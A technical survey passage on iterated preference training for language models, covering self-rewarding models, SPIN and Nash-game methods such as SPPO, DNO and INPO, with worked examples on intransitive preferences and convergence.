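Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gives a clear contrast, but it also selects the annotator's largest errors. Suppose all the answers to a prompt are equally good and the scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average gap between the highest and lowest scores is then 1.1 for two answers, 2.1 for four and 3.5 for sixteen. A rule that accepts only pairs with a minimum gap will therefore accept more pairs with no real difference in quality as more answers are sampled.

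Tsai and colleagues used such a rule with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o scored these and its own answer from 0 to 6. A preferred answer needed a score of at least 5, and a rejected one had to score at least two points lower. A one-point gap was enough when the policy's answer beat GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. Each round also reused up to 30% of the pairs from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that, to preserve what the policy had already learned.

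*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) argues that alignment improves when the candidate answers are varied as well as fresh, so a developer may not want every answer to come from the current policy.

### A model that labels its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write answers and to judge them. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example evaluations. Another fine-tuned model had written the evaluations, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

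In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model being trained wrote four answers to each. It then scored each answer out of five, three times, awarding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. DPO trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest, leaving out ties. The first DPO round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The last column of the table shows how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

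| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Answer length (first row = 1) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.9% | 1.0 | 78.7% |
| After one round of DPO | 15.4% | 1.4 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds of DPO | 20.4% | 2.3 | 81.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge even though the DPO rounds added no new examples of judging. But most of its ability came from the initial examples. A model fine-tuned without them agreed with people only 65.1% of the time.

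The win rates in the table are not length-controlled, and answers more than doubled in length, so length alone may explain some of the apparent gain. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two DPO rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods generally do poorly on maths. It also describes a follow-up method in which the model evaluates its own judgements as well as its answers.

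A simpler form of self-reward shows how a model can amplify its own errors. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. With the reference reset each round and η = 1, the update becomes

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)².

Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round and 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. This helps when the most likely answer is right, but makes that answer just as dominant when it is wrong. A model that follows a judging prompt can do better, because it may recognise a mistake it would make when writing. But if it makes the same mistake when judging, nothing in the loop corrects it.

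Answers can still get longer when an outside annotator scores them. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the answers, and Mistral 7B's average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters in three rounds.

### SPIN: learning from demonstrations alone

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) needs no annotator during training. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a dataset of demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers. The previous model, π_t, writes its own answer y' to each prompt. The demonstration y always counts as the preferred answer, and y' always counts as the rejected one. The new policy minimises

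L_SPIN = E[ −log σ( η log( π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) − η log( π(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x) ) ) ].

This is the DPO loss with the previous model as the reference. Chen and colleagues write λ for the coefficient η.

They derive the loss from a game between two players. The main player gives each answer a score f(x,y), which should be high for demonstrations and low for answers from π_t. The opponent then looks for a policy whose answers get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from π_t:

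maximise E( f(x,y) ) − η · KL( π ‖ π_t ).

The solution has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, π_t(y|x) · exp( f(x,y)/η ), rescaled to sum to one. Chen and colleagues restrict the scores to the form f(x,y) = η log( π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ). Substituting this into the solution gives π itself. The model trained to distinguish demonstrations from the previous version's answers is therefore also the next opponent, so each round needs only one training run.

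### When SPIN stops

Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops only when the model's distribution matches the demonstrations' distribution, p_data. The theorem assumes that the network can represent p_data exactly.

Suppose first that π_t already equals p_data. The demonstration and the model's answer then come from the same distribution, so any margin m is as likely as −m. Because −log σ is convex, its average over m and −m is at least its value at zero, log 2. Keeping the model unchanged gives a loss of exactly log 2, so no other policy can achieve a lower loss.

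If π_t differs from p_data, moving to p_data lowers the loss for small enough values of η. The reduction is approximately

(η/2) · [ KL( p_data ‖ π_t ) + KL( π_t ‖ p_data ) ].

Both divergences are positive, so π_t cannot be the minimum. The theorem guarantees only that some suitable η exists, not that every setting works or that benchmark scores rise each round.

Another theorem gives the exact result of one round, if training reaches the minimum and the network can represent it:

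π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · ( p_data(y|x)/π_t(y|x) )^(1/η).

If 80% of demonstrations are of one kind and the model gives that kind 40% of the time, the next model gives it 49% of the time with η = 5, 62% with η = 2 and 80% with η = 1. When η is below 1, the step overshoots the 80%. With η = 0.1, the value in most of Chen and colleagues' rounds, the model would give that kind of answer almost every time, and the next round, if trained to the exact minimum of the loss, would overshoot even further in the opposite direction. Real training probably stops well before the minimum, so the learning rate and number of steps matter as much as η.

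### The 2024 results and later tests

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had been fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 conversations. They took 50,000 prompts from the same set and had the model generate a new answer to each in every round. From the second round on, they also reused the previous round's answers.

SPIN raised the model's average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths from 58.1 to 63.2 in four rounds. Another epoch of supervised fine-tuning instead of SPIN lowered the score from 58.1 to 57.2. A version trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 scored 61.3, which SPIN passed in its second round. Training for longer on the first round's answers did not match the gain from generating new ones.

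Two later papers that proposed replacements for the method also repeated it. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Mistral 7B, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used Zephyr 7B. Each paper averaged scores over ten tests, but the sets of tests differ, so scores in the table are comparable only within a column.

| SPIN round | Original, Zephyr | *Triplets* paper, Zephyr | *SPACE* paper, Mistral |
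|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1 | 38.6 | 48.4 |
| 1 | 60.8 | 40.1 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 62.1 | 39.8 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 41.1 | 49.3 |
| 4 | 63.2 | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| 5 | – | 40.6 | 48.6 |

Both reruns found smaller gains and a decline after the third round. Differences in set-up may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues raised η from 0.1 to 5 in their last round, which limits how much the model changes late in training, and the reruns reportedly used only fresh answers in each round. Chen and colleagues also note on their code page that the maintainers of the starting model have since changed it.

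The *Triplets* paper also found that SPIN had a smaller advantage over supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same 50,000 examples scored 40.7, just below SPIN's best result, and fine-tuning on all 200,000 scored 42.0, above SPIN's best.

Both papers attribute the decline to a loss of training signal. If the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the SPIN loss is log 2 whatever the policy. But if the two answers are different draws from the same distribution, the loss does depend on the policy. The stopping theorem shows that leaving the policy unchanged is still best on average in this case. Noise is a more likely problem, because with only one demonstration per prompt, random differences between the two answers still change the model, and these changes may not cancel out.

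In the SPACE experiments, the implicit scores of both the demonstrations and the model's answers fell during SPIN training, as can happen with DPO. SPACE gives each answer its own term. With one generated answer per demonstration, the loss is

−log σ( log( π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) ) − log σ( −log( π(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x) ) ).

The first term rises if the demonstration becomes less likely, so a growing gap can no longer hide the decline. SPACE reached 52.4 after five rounds on Mistral. T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets*, removes the reference policy from the scores and adds a comparison between the latest model's answer and the starting model's. It reached 43.5 on Zephyr. Neither method's average score fell in any round, but the papers share a first author and several co-authors, so an independent test would be useful.

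### What fixed winners cannot teach

SPIN stops improving the model once its answers match the distribution of the demonstrations, so the quality of the demonstrations limits how good the model can get. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes SPIN's goal as recovering a policy at the level of the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues call the demonstrations human-annotated, but UltraChat's conversations came from OpenAI models. The small model in the experiments therefore improved with outside help, by getting closer to stronger models' answers.

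SPIN also treats every demonstration as better than the model's answer. This assumption becomes less accurate in later rounds because, as the model improves, more of its answers will match or beat the demonstrations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, point out that some demonstrations may be no better than the model's answers, or partly worse. They propose a loss that limits how large the implicit rewards can become, so that such pairs do less damage.

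In a spreadsheet, for example, SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result, but plain SPIN trains the model away from the one it wrote if the demonstration uses the other. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) runs the formulas to separate errors from differences in style. For open-ended questions, an annotator can rate the demonstration and the model's answer together, which beat a SPIN-style rule in tests by Tsai and colleagues.

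### Three meanings of self-play

Researchers use "self-play" for several kinds of training that have different goals.

| Meaning | How a winner is chosen | Goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from one's own samples | An annotator compares the model's answers | Answers that the annotator scores highly | Self-Rewarding Language Models |
| Competing with an earlier version | The demonstration always beats the earlier version's answer | Answers that match the demonstrations | SPIN |
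| Solving a game | A preference function compares answers from two policies | A Nash policy, preferred at least half the time on average against every other policy | Direct Nash Optimization |

Chen and colleagues took inspiration for SPIN from programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine the winner, so a program can be rewarded for finding moves better than any in its training data. SPIN has no such test, because it always treats the demonstration as the winner. Iterated DPO can reward an answer better than any demonstration, but only if the annotator recognises that it is better.

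The same training procedure can fit more than one of these meanings. Tsai and colleagues' practical version of Direct Nash Optimization is a form of iterated DPO with a reset reference, although the theory behind it is about a game. The distinction matters most when preferences are not transitive, because a model can then beat its predecessor in every round and still lose to an older version, whereas no opponent beats a Nash policy on average.

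## Preference as a two-player game and the algorithms that solve it

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. These preferences are intransitive, forming a cycle in which every answer loses to one of the others. The table shows how often people prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column, with an answer's comparison with itself counted as 50%.

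| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 70% | 43% | 10% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 47% | 30% |

If a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can match the majority on every pair, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

### What a reward model does with a cycle

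A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry reward to these preferences. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives A a reward of 0.69, C 0.14 and B 0. The fitted model reproduces each answer's total number of wins, so A, which has the best average record, comes first. But the model predicts the wrong majority preference in two of the three pairs. It predicts that 63% of people prefer A to C, when only 40% do, and that 47% prefer B to C, when 70% do.

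RLHF with this reward, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1 produces a model that answers A 99.5% of the time, and DPO trained on the same comparisons has the same optimum. But a model that always answers C would be preferred to this one about 60% of the time.

The fitted reward also depends on how often each answer appears in the data, even if people's preferences stay the same. If the policy that generated the comparisons gave A and C 45% of the time each and B only 10%, A would have few chances to beat B. The best fit would then rank C first and predict that it beats A 53% of the time.

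*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function reproduces every majority preference unless the majorities form a cycle. Even then, the reward may give the wrong percentages, because the Bradley–Terry model restricts those too. The paper also shows that cycles arise under mild conditions when each person's ranking follows a Luce-type choice model. This result does not measure how often cycles occur in real preference data.

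Cycles can come from individuals or from groups. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) cite psychological evidence that individuals sometimes choose intransitively, and argue that combining many people's judgements makes cycles more likely. But combining the judgements of consistent people cannot produce the percentages in the A, B, C example. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so if everyone had a fixed ranking, the percentages would add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 220%, so at least 20% of people would have to hold the whole cycle themselves.

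*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a milder example with three groups and three answers, X, Y and Z. The first group prefers Y to X, the second prefers X to Z and the third prefers Z to Y. Each group picks at random when comparing either of the other two pairs. If the first group makes up 30% of people and the others 35% each, X has the highest fitted reward. If the first group grows to 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, Y has the highest. A policy that maximises the reward therefore switches completely from X to Y after a small change in the population.

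### The game and its solution

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference function P(y ≻ y'|x), the probability that a person prefers y to y'. A model of this function takes both answers as input and outputs a probability, so it can represent cyclic preferences. With enough data, its prediction for a pair also doesn't depend on how often that pair was sampled.

A single answer no longer has a fixed quality, so the goal has to involve an opponent. Let P(π ≻ π') be the average of P(y ≻ y'|x) over prompts, answers y from π and answers y' from π'. In the game, one player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π'), while the other chooses π' and receives the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The aim is to find the policy with the best worst case:

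maximise over π: the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π').

A policy that solves this problem is a Nash policy. Researchers also call it a minimax winner or a von Neumann winner. Always answering A guarantees only 40%, because an opponent can answer C. The Nash policy mixes the answers, giving A with probability 2/7, B with 1/7 and C with 4/7. The win rate of each answer against this mixture is

- A: (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4) / 7 = 3.5/7 = 0.5
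- B: (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.7) / 7 = 3.5/7 = 0.5
- C: (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.5) / 7 = 3.5/7 = 0.5

No single answer beats the mixture, so no combination of answers does either. In a cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to how far the preference between the other two is from an even split. C gets the largest share because the preference for A over B is 40 points above even, compared with 20 for B over C and 10 for C over A.

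Mixing also makes the solution less sensitive to small changes in the population. In the example with X, Y and Z, the Nash shares are 35%, 35% and 30% for the original population and 32%, 32% and 36% for the changed one.

However, the Nash policy gives B one seventh of the time, although 90% of people prefer A to B. It includes B because B is the only answer that usually beats C. This protects against an opponent that always answers C, but a chatbot's user normally sees only one answer, so there is no opponent to protect against. Users who get B might reasonably wish the developer had chosen A. The Nash policy is easiest to justify when different groups really do prefer different answers and the developer doesn't want to ignore any of them. If the cycle comes from careless labelling, a reward model that removes it may be the better choice.

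When a reward does explain the preferences, and the policy can be any distribution, the Nash policy gives the answer with the highest reward. Munos and colleagues point out that when the choice of policies is restricted, the Nash policy can differ from the one with the highest average reward, even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always gives an answer with a reward of 1, while a second gives an answer with a reward of 10 in 20% of cases and 0 otherwise. The second policy has twice the average reward, but people prefer its answer only 42% of the time.

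### Why one model can play both sides

The standard way to solve such a game is to train two players against each other. For language models, this would require keeping two large models in memory, and such adversarial training is often unstable.

Swamy and colleagues prove that one model is enough, because the game is symmetric. Swapping the two answers turns a preference of p into 1 − p, so both players face the same problem. If two copies of a model start with the same probabilities and use the same learning rule, each faces an identical opponent in the first round, so both calculate the same win rates and make the same update. They therefore stay identical in every later round, and a developer can delete one copy and train the other against itself.

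### The shared update

Let P(y ≻ π_t) be the win rate of answer y against the current policy, averaged over that policy's answers. The algorithms in this section all approximate the same step:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp( P(y ≻ π_t)/η ).

The formula solves the RLHF problem from the start of the report, with the win rate as the reward and the previous round's model as the reference. It maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − η · KL( π ‖ π_t ). The reward now changes every round because the opponent does. Game theorists call this rule Hedge, or multiplicative weights.

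The table follows one step from the uniform policy with η = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Win rate against the starting policy | 0.600 | 0.433 | 0.467 |
| Exponential of the win rate | 1.822 | 1.542 | 1.595 |
| Probability after one step | 0.367 | 0.311 | 0.322 |
| Nash policy | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.571 |

The first step moves the policy towards A, as it would with a reward model. A and C both move away from their Nash probabilities, and only B moves towards its Nash probability. Even so, the new policy beats the old one 50.5% of the time. An exact step can never make the policy lose to its predecessor on average, because leaving the policy unchanged would give 50% with no KL penalty.

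The direction changes as B becomes rarer, because A meets its easiest opponent less often. If the policy gave A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, C would win 54% of comparisons with the policy's responses and A would win 51%, so the next step would favour C. Over many rounds with suitably small steps, the average of all the policies approaches the Nash policy, although the latest policy may not.

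A spreadsheet can do this calculation for three answers, but a language model has far too many possible answers to compute each one's win rate, or the sum needed to make the new probabilities add up to one. The algorithms differ mainly in how they avoid these two calculations.

### The origins: SPO and Nash-MD

Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), keeps reinforcement learning and changes only the reward. The policy produces several attempts, a preference function compares them, and each attempt's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then trains the policy on these rewards. For simulated robots, the researchers compared each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. Training a language model requires at least two fresh answers to every prompt, because answers to different prompts are not comparable.

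One experiment tested SPO on a preference cycle, created by combining three groups of simulated raters, each with consistent preferences over three options. SPO found the Nash policy almost exactly for a range of group sizes. Training with a reward model, even one updated continuously, typically ended with a policy that always chose the same option.

When the researchers added noise by flipping some preferences at random, SPO matched the reward-based method on some robot tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many comparisons, which cancels some of the noise, while this version of SPO used each preference directly.

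Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, adds a penalty with coefficient τ for moving away from the original reference policy. It also changes the opponent to a mixture of the current policy and the reference:

π_mix(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 − τ/η) · π_ref(y|x)^(τ/η).

The update then starts from π_mix and uses win rates against it. If the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the reference is uniform and τ/η is 0.25, then the opponent π_mix gives them probabilities of 0.54, 0.14 and 0.32. Mixing in the reference therefore makes rare answers more likely.

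The version for language models samples one answer from the policy and one from the mixture, then uses the preference between them as the reward in a policy-gradient step. It has to approximate the mixture, because sampling whole answers from the exact one is not practical. The mixing weight can be set freely. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, the model faces only itself when the weight is 0 and only the reference when it is 1. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation test, weights between 0.125 and 0.375 worked best.

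### SPPO: a target for each answer

Later algorithms replace reinforcement learning with a supervised-style loss, as DPO does. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, call theirs SPPO. Taking the logarithm of the shared update gives

log( π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) = P(y ≻ π_t)/η − log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that normalises the probabilities. SPPO estimates the win rate from a small sample, writing it P̂(y), and replaces log Z(x) with the constant 1/(2η). The policy then minimises the average of

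[ log( π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) − ( P̂(y) − 1/2 )/η ]².

An answer's probability should rise if it wins more than half its comparisons, fall if it wins fewer than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half.

The constant is a reasonable guess because a policy's average win rate against itself is always 1/2. In the A, B, C example with η = 1, the true value of log Z is 0.503. SPPO's targets for the change in log-probability are 0.100 for A, −0.067 for B and −0.033 for C, while the exact changes are 0.097, −0.069 and −0.036.

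The approximation gets worse as η shrinks, because answers with high win rates then dominate the sum. SPPO's experiments used η = 0.001, which Wu, Sun and colleagues report as 1,000 because they define η as the inverse of the coefficient used here. At that value, the true log Z in the example would be 599, compared with a constant of 500. An answer that wins 80% of its comparisons would have a target increase of 300 in log-probability, which is impossible if it starts at −200, because log-probabilities cannot exceed zero.

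Training therefore cannot reach many of these targets. In practice, the direction and relative size of each push matter. At the start of a round, the push on an answer is proportional to P̂(y) − 1/2, much like a policy-gradient step in which the advantage is the win rate minus one half. Wu, Sun and colleagues draw the same connection.

In each round, the policy generates five answers to a prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares every pair. Each answer's estimated win rate is its average probability of winning against all five answers, including itself, so the estimates fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Training uses only the answers with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores, to allow a fair comparison with iterated DPO.

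Separate targets also address a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while both answers become less likely. With one pair and a certain label, the SPPO loss in terms of implicit scores is

( u(x,y_w) − 1/2 )² + ( u(x,y_l) + 1/2 )².

The two policy states compared earlier, one with scores of 0.2 and −0.5 and the other with −0.3 and −1.0, have the same DPO loss of 0.40. Their SPPO losses are 0.09 and 0.89, so the loss is much lower for the first state, in which the preferred answer has become more likely.

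### DNO: fitting differences in win rate

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) removes the normaliser exactly, using the same cancellation as DPO. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, take two answers, y₁ and y₂, and subtract one log-update from the other. The term log Z(x) disappears, which leaves

η log( π_{t+1}(y₁|x)/π_t(y₁|x) ) − η log( π_{t+1}(y₂|x)/π_t(y₂|x) ) = P(y₁ ≻ π_t) − P(y₂ ≻ π_t).

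The left side is DPO's margin, m, with the previous round's model as the reference. DNO passes both sides through the logistic function and fits them with the loss

−z log σ(m) − (1 − z) log σ(−m), where z = σ( P(y₁ ≻ π_t) − P(y₂ ≻ π_t) ).

If z were 1, this would be the DPO loss. But z is usually a fraction, and the loss is lowest when m equals the difference in win rates. The table gives the targets for the first step of the example. The last column is for the next algorithm, INPO.

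| Pair | People who prefer the first | Difference in win rate | DNO target z | Average INPO target for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | +0.167 | 0.542 | +0.4 |
| A and C | 40% | +0.133 | 0.533 | −0.1 |
| B and C | 70% | −0.033 | 0.492 | +0.2 |

DNO's target compares y₁ and y₂ by their average win rates against the current policy's responses, not by the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂. It raises A relative to C because A has the higher average win rate, even though most people prefer C to A.

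The answers in a training pair can come from any source, including a stronger model, because the correct target for the pair does not depend on who wrote them. But computing the target requires both answers' win rates against the current policy, and estimating these accurately takes many comparisons.

*REBEL* (2024) describes a method similar to DNO that fits the same difference with a squared loss. It can estimate the difference by comparing both answers with another sample from the current policy, using a win or loss in place of each probability.

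### INPO: learning without win rates

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates altogether. Their method, INPO, samples two answers from the current policy and asks which is better. Let h be the change in the log-probability gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one:

h = log( π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) ) − log( π_t(y_w|x)/π_t(y_l|x) ).

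INPO minimises the average of (h − 1/(2η))², so h has the same target, 1/(2η), for every labelled pair, whether the preference was overwhelming or nearly even.

This works because the labels disagree when a preference is close. With η = 1, a comparison of A and B gives A a target of +0.5 in 90% of cases and −0.5 in the other 10%, or +0.4 on average. The averages are −0.1 for A over C and +0.2 for B over C, as the last column of the table shows.

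No policy can match all three numbers. Each answer has only one log-probability, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and 0.4 + 0.2 is not −0.1. Minimising the squared loss gives the closest set of gaps that do add up, which is +0.167, +0.133 and −0.033. These are the win-rate differences in the DNO column, so INPO makes the same step as DNO without calculating a win rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds whenever both answers are random samples from the current policy.

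The full method also includes a penalty τ for moving away from the original reference policy. The gap under π_t in the formula for h then becomes 1 − τ/η times the gap under π_t plus τ/η times the gap under π_ref.

The experiments did not follow the sampling condition. For each prompt, the policy generated eight answers, and a knockout tournament judged by a preference model picked the best and worst. This took 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. But a pair chosen because its answers clearly differ nearly always gets the same label, so the labels no longer average out to the right target. INPO pushes every selected pair towards the same gap of 1/(2η), however large the difference in win rate. If preferences form a cycle, the winner of the tournament also depends on which answers meet first.

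### DNO in practice

Rosset and colleagues' practical version of DNO replaces the win-rate targets with ordinary DPO labels. It is a form of iterated DPO that Tsai and colleagues later repeated. A teacher scores its own answer and five from the policy, and DPO trains on pairs with a large gap in score, plus some older pairs. In the original experiments, the teacher was GPT-4 Turbo, and a one-point gap was enough whenever the preferred answer came from the policy, whether the rejected answer was the teacher's or another of the policy's.

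The teacher's answer can lose, unlike the demonstrations in SPIN. The table shows how the new pairs changed over three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Round | Teacher's answer preferred to policy's | Policy's answer preferred to teacher's | Both from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 |
| 2 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 |

By the third round, 64% of the new pairs trained the policy to prefer one of its own answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. A rule like SPIN's would have labelled these useful comparisons the wrong way round, at least according to GPT-4 Turbo. The 64% figure does not show that the policy had become better than its teacher, because the relaxed gap made such pairs easier to form and there were five policy answers for each teacher answer.

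### The gap between DPO labels and the theory

DPO treats the preferred answer as certain to win, which corresponds to a target of z = 1. In the theory, z can be at most σ(1), or about 0.73, because two win rates differ by at most 1. With a target of 0.73, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 1, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Rosset and colleagues bring the targets closer to DPO's label of 1 by rescaling. Multiplying the win rates and η by the same number c leaves the shared update unchanged, because only their ratio appears in it, but the target becomes σ(c × difference in win rate). With c = 10, a difference of 0.5 gives a target of 0.993, which is close enough to DPO's label. A difference of 0.1 gives only 0.73, so the method discards pairs with small differences. A larger c would bring more targets close to 1, but the theory's error bound gets worse as c grows.

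After the rescaling, the coefficient β in the DPO loss stands for c × η, so a typical β of 0.1 with c = 10 means that η is 0.01. With that η, an exact update would raise the probability of one answer relative to another by a factor of about 22,000 if its win rate were just 0.1 higher. The convergence theory requires much smaller steps. Real training stops long before completing such an update, so the learning rate and the amount of data determine the true step size, and the theory gives no guidance on either.

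Tsai and colleagues also point out that a two-point gap on a rating scale is not a measured difference in win rate, so nobody knows how close the true targets of the selected pairs are to 1. Testing several values of β with the same rating gap would help check the rescaling argument, but their experiments used only β = 0.1.

DPO may approximate the game even without large gaps. If it trains on random pairs of answers from the current policy, with each label from a single comparison, it fits a Bradley–Terry reward to those answers. In the A, B, C example, the fitted reward differences are 0.69 for A over B, 0.55 for A over C and −0.14 for B over C. Each is about 4.1 times the corresponding difference in win rate, so one round takes almost the same step as the shared update would with η equal to about β/4. The two steps are close because the logistic function is nearly a straight line with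 a slope of 1/4 around zero, so the match would be worse for more lopsided preferences. Swamy and colleagues similarly suggest that iterated DPO may find the Nash policy on average if it refreshes its data often enough.

The practical algorithms also differ in whether they can detect a cycle. PairRM compares two answers at a time and can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Practical DNO uses GPT-4 Turbo to give each answer in a list a single score, so the preferences within that list can't form a cycle. An answer's score may depend on which other answers are in the list, but that is a much weaker form of intransitivity than the theory allows.

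A preference model can help even when preferences contain no cycles. Zhang and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry reward models predict people's choices about 70% of the time and that models that read both answers together do clearly better. A gain from SPPO or INPO could therefore come from more accurate labels, newly generated answers or the loss itself. Tsai and colleagues did not test whether DNO handles intransitive preferences, and the other language-model experiments did not isolate this ability either. The direct evidence comes from SPO's small simulations, where the researchers built a cycle into the preferences and could calculate the right answer.

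## Whether self-play settles: cycling, regularisation and exploration

An exact step of the shared update produces a policy that wins at least 50% of the time against the one it replaces, but many such steps can leave the model no closer to the Nash policy. The next table tracks the update in the A, B, C game, starting from the uniform policy with η = 0.5. The best reply to a policy is the single answer that wins most often against it. No reply wins more than 50% of the time against the Nash policy.

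| Round | Latest policy (A, B, C) | Best reply wins | Average of all policies so far | Best reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 60% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 60% |
| 6 | 0.60, 0.06, 0.34 | 55% | 0.50, 0.19, 0.31 | 54% |
| 23 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.86 | 64% | 0.36, 0.07, 0.56 | 52% |
| 35 | 0.17, 0.55, 0.28 | 69% | 0.27, 0.14, 0.59 | 51% |
| 40 | 0.69, 0.16, 0.15 | 55% | 0.29, 0.17, 0.54 | 51% |
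| Nash policy | 0.29, 0.14, 0.57 | 50% | – | – |

Once the policy mostly answers A, it moves to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C, and then back to A, which beats B. At round 35, the policy is easier to beat than it was at the start of training.

The policy also moves further from the Nash policy as it circles. The KL divergence from the Nash policy to the latest policy is 0.14 at the start, 0.26 at round 23 and 0.50 at round 40. Each step raises it by the logarithm of the average of exp((win rate − 1/2)/η) over the policy's own answers. Their average win rate is exactly 1/2 and the exponential is convex, so the increase is positive unless every answer wins exactly half the time. This is true for any step size, though smaller steps make the divergence grow more slowly.

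The average policy does better because the errors on opposite sides of the circle cancel. In this game, each round changes log( π(A)/π(C) ) by (0.7 · π_t(B) − 0.1)/η, which is zero when B has its Nash share of 1/7. Over T rounds, these changes add up to T times the same expression, with B's average share in place of π_t(B). If the total grows more slowly than T, B's average share approaches 1/7.

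Game theorists call this average-iterate convergence. In last-iterate convergence, the latest policy approaches the solution. The difference matters because developers normally deploy one checkpoint, and using the average policy would mean storing the model from every round and picking one at random for each answer. Averaging the models' weights would not give the same result, because a network's output probabilities are not a linear function of its weights.

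### A fixed anchor

The simplest remedy is the penalty τ for moving away from the original reference policy, which Nash-MD and INPO already include. At each round it shrinks the log-ratio between the policy and the reference by a factor of 1 − τ/η, and a large enough penalty turns the spiral inwards. The latest policy then converges, but to the solution of a changed game in which both players pay for leaving the reference. That solution satisfies

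π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y ≻ π)/τ ).

The table gives this policy for the A, B, C game with a uniform reference. The last column shows how many rounds the update takes, near the solution, to cut the remaining distance a thousandfold with η = 0.5.

| τ | Solution (A, B, C) | Best reply wins in the original game | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39, 0.28, 0.33 | 58% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.43, 0.15, 0.42 | 52% | 38 |
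| 0.02 | 0.33, 0.13, 0.54 | 51% | about 400 |

A weak penalty brings the solution close to the original Nash policy but slows training. A developer may prefer the penalised solution to the original Nash policy if the preference model's judgements are reliable only near the reference policy.

### Moving the anchor

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, try to keep last-iterate convergence while still reaching a Nash policy of the original game. They solve the game with one anchor, make the solution the new anchor, and repeat. They prove that each solution is closer to a Nash policy of the original game than the previous anchor was, unless that anchor was already a Nash policy.

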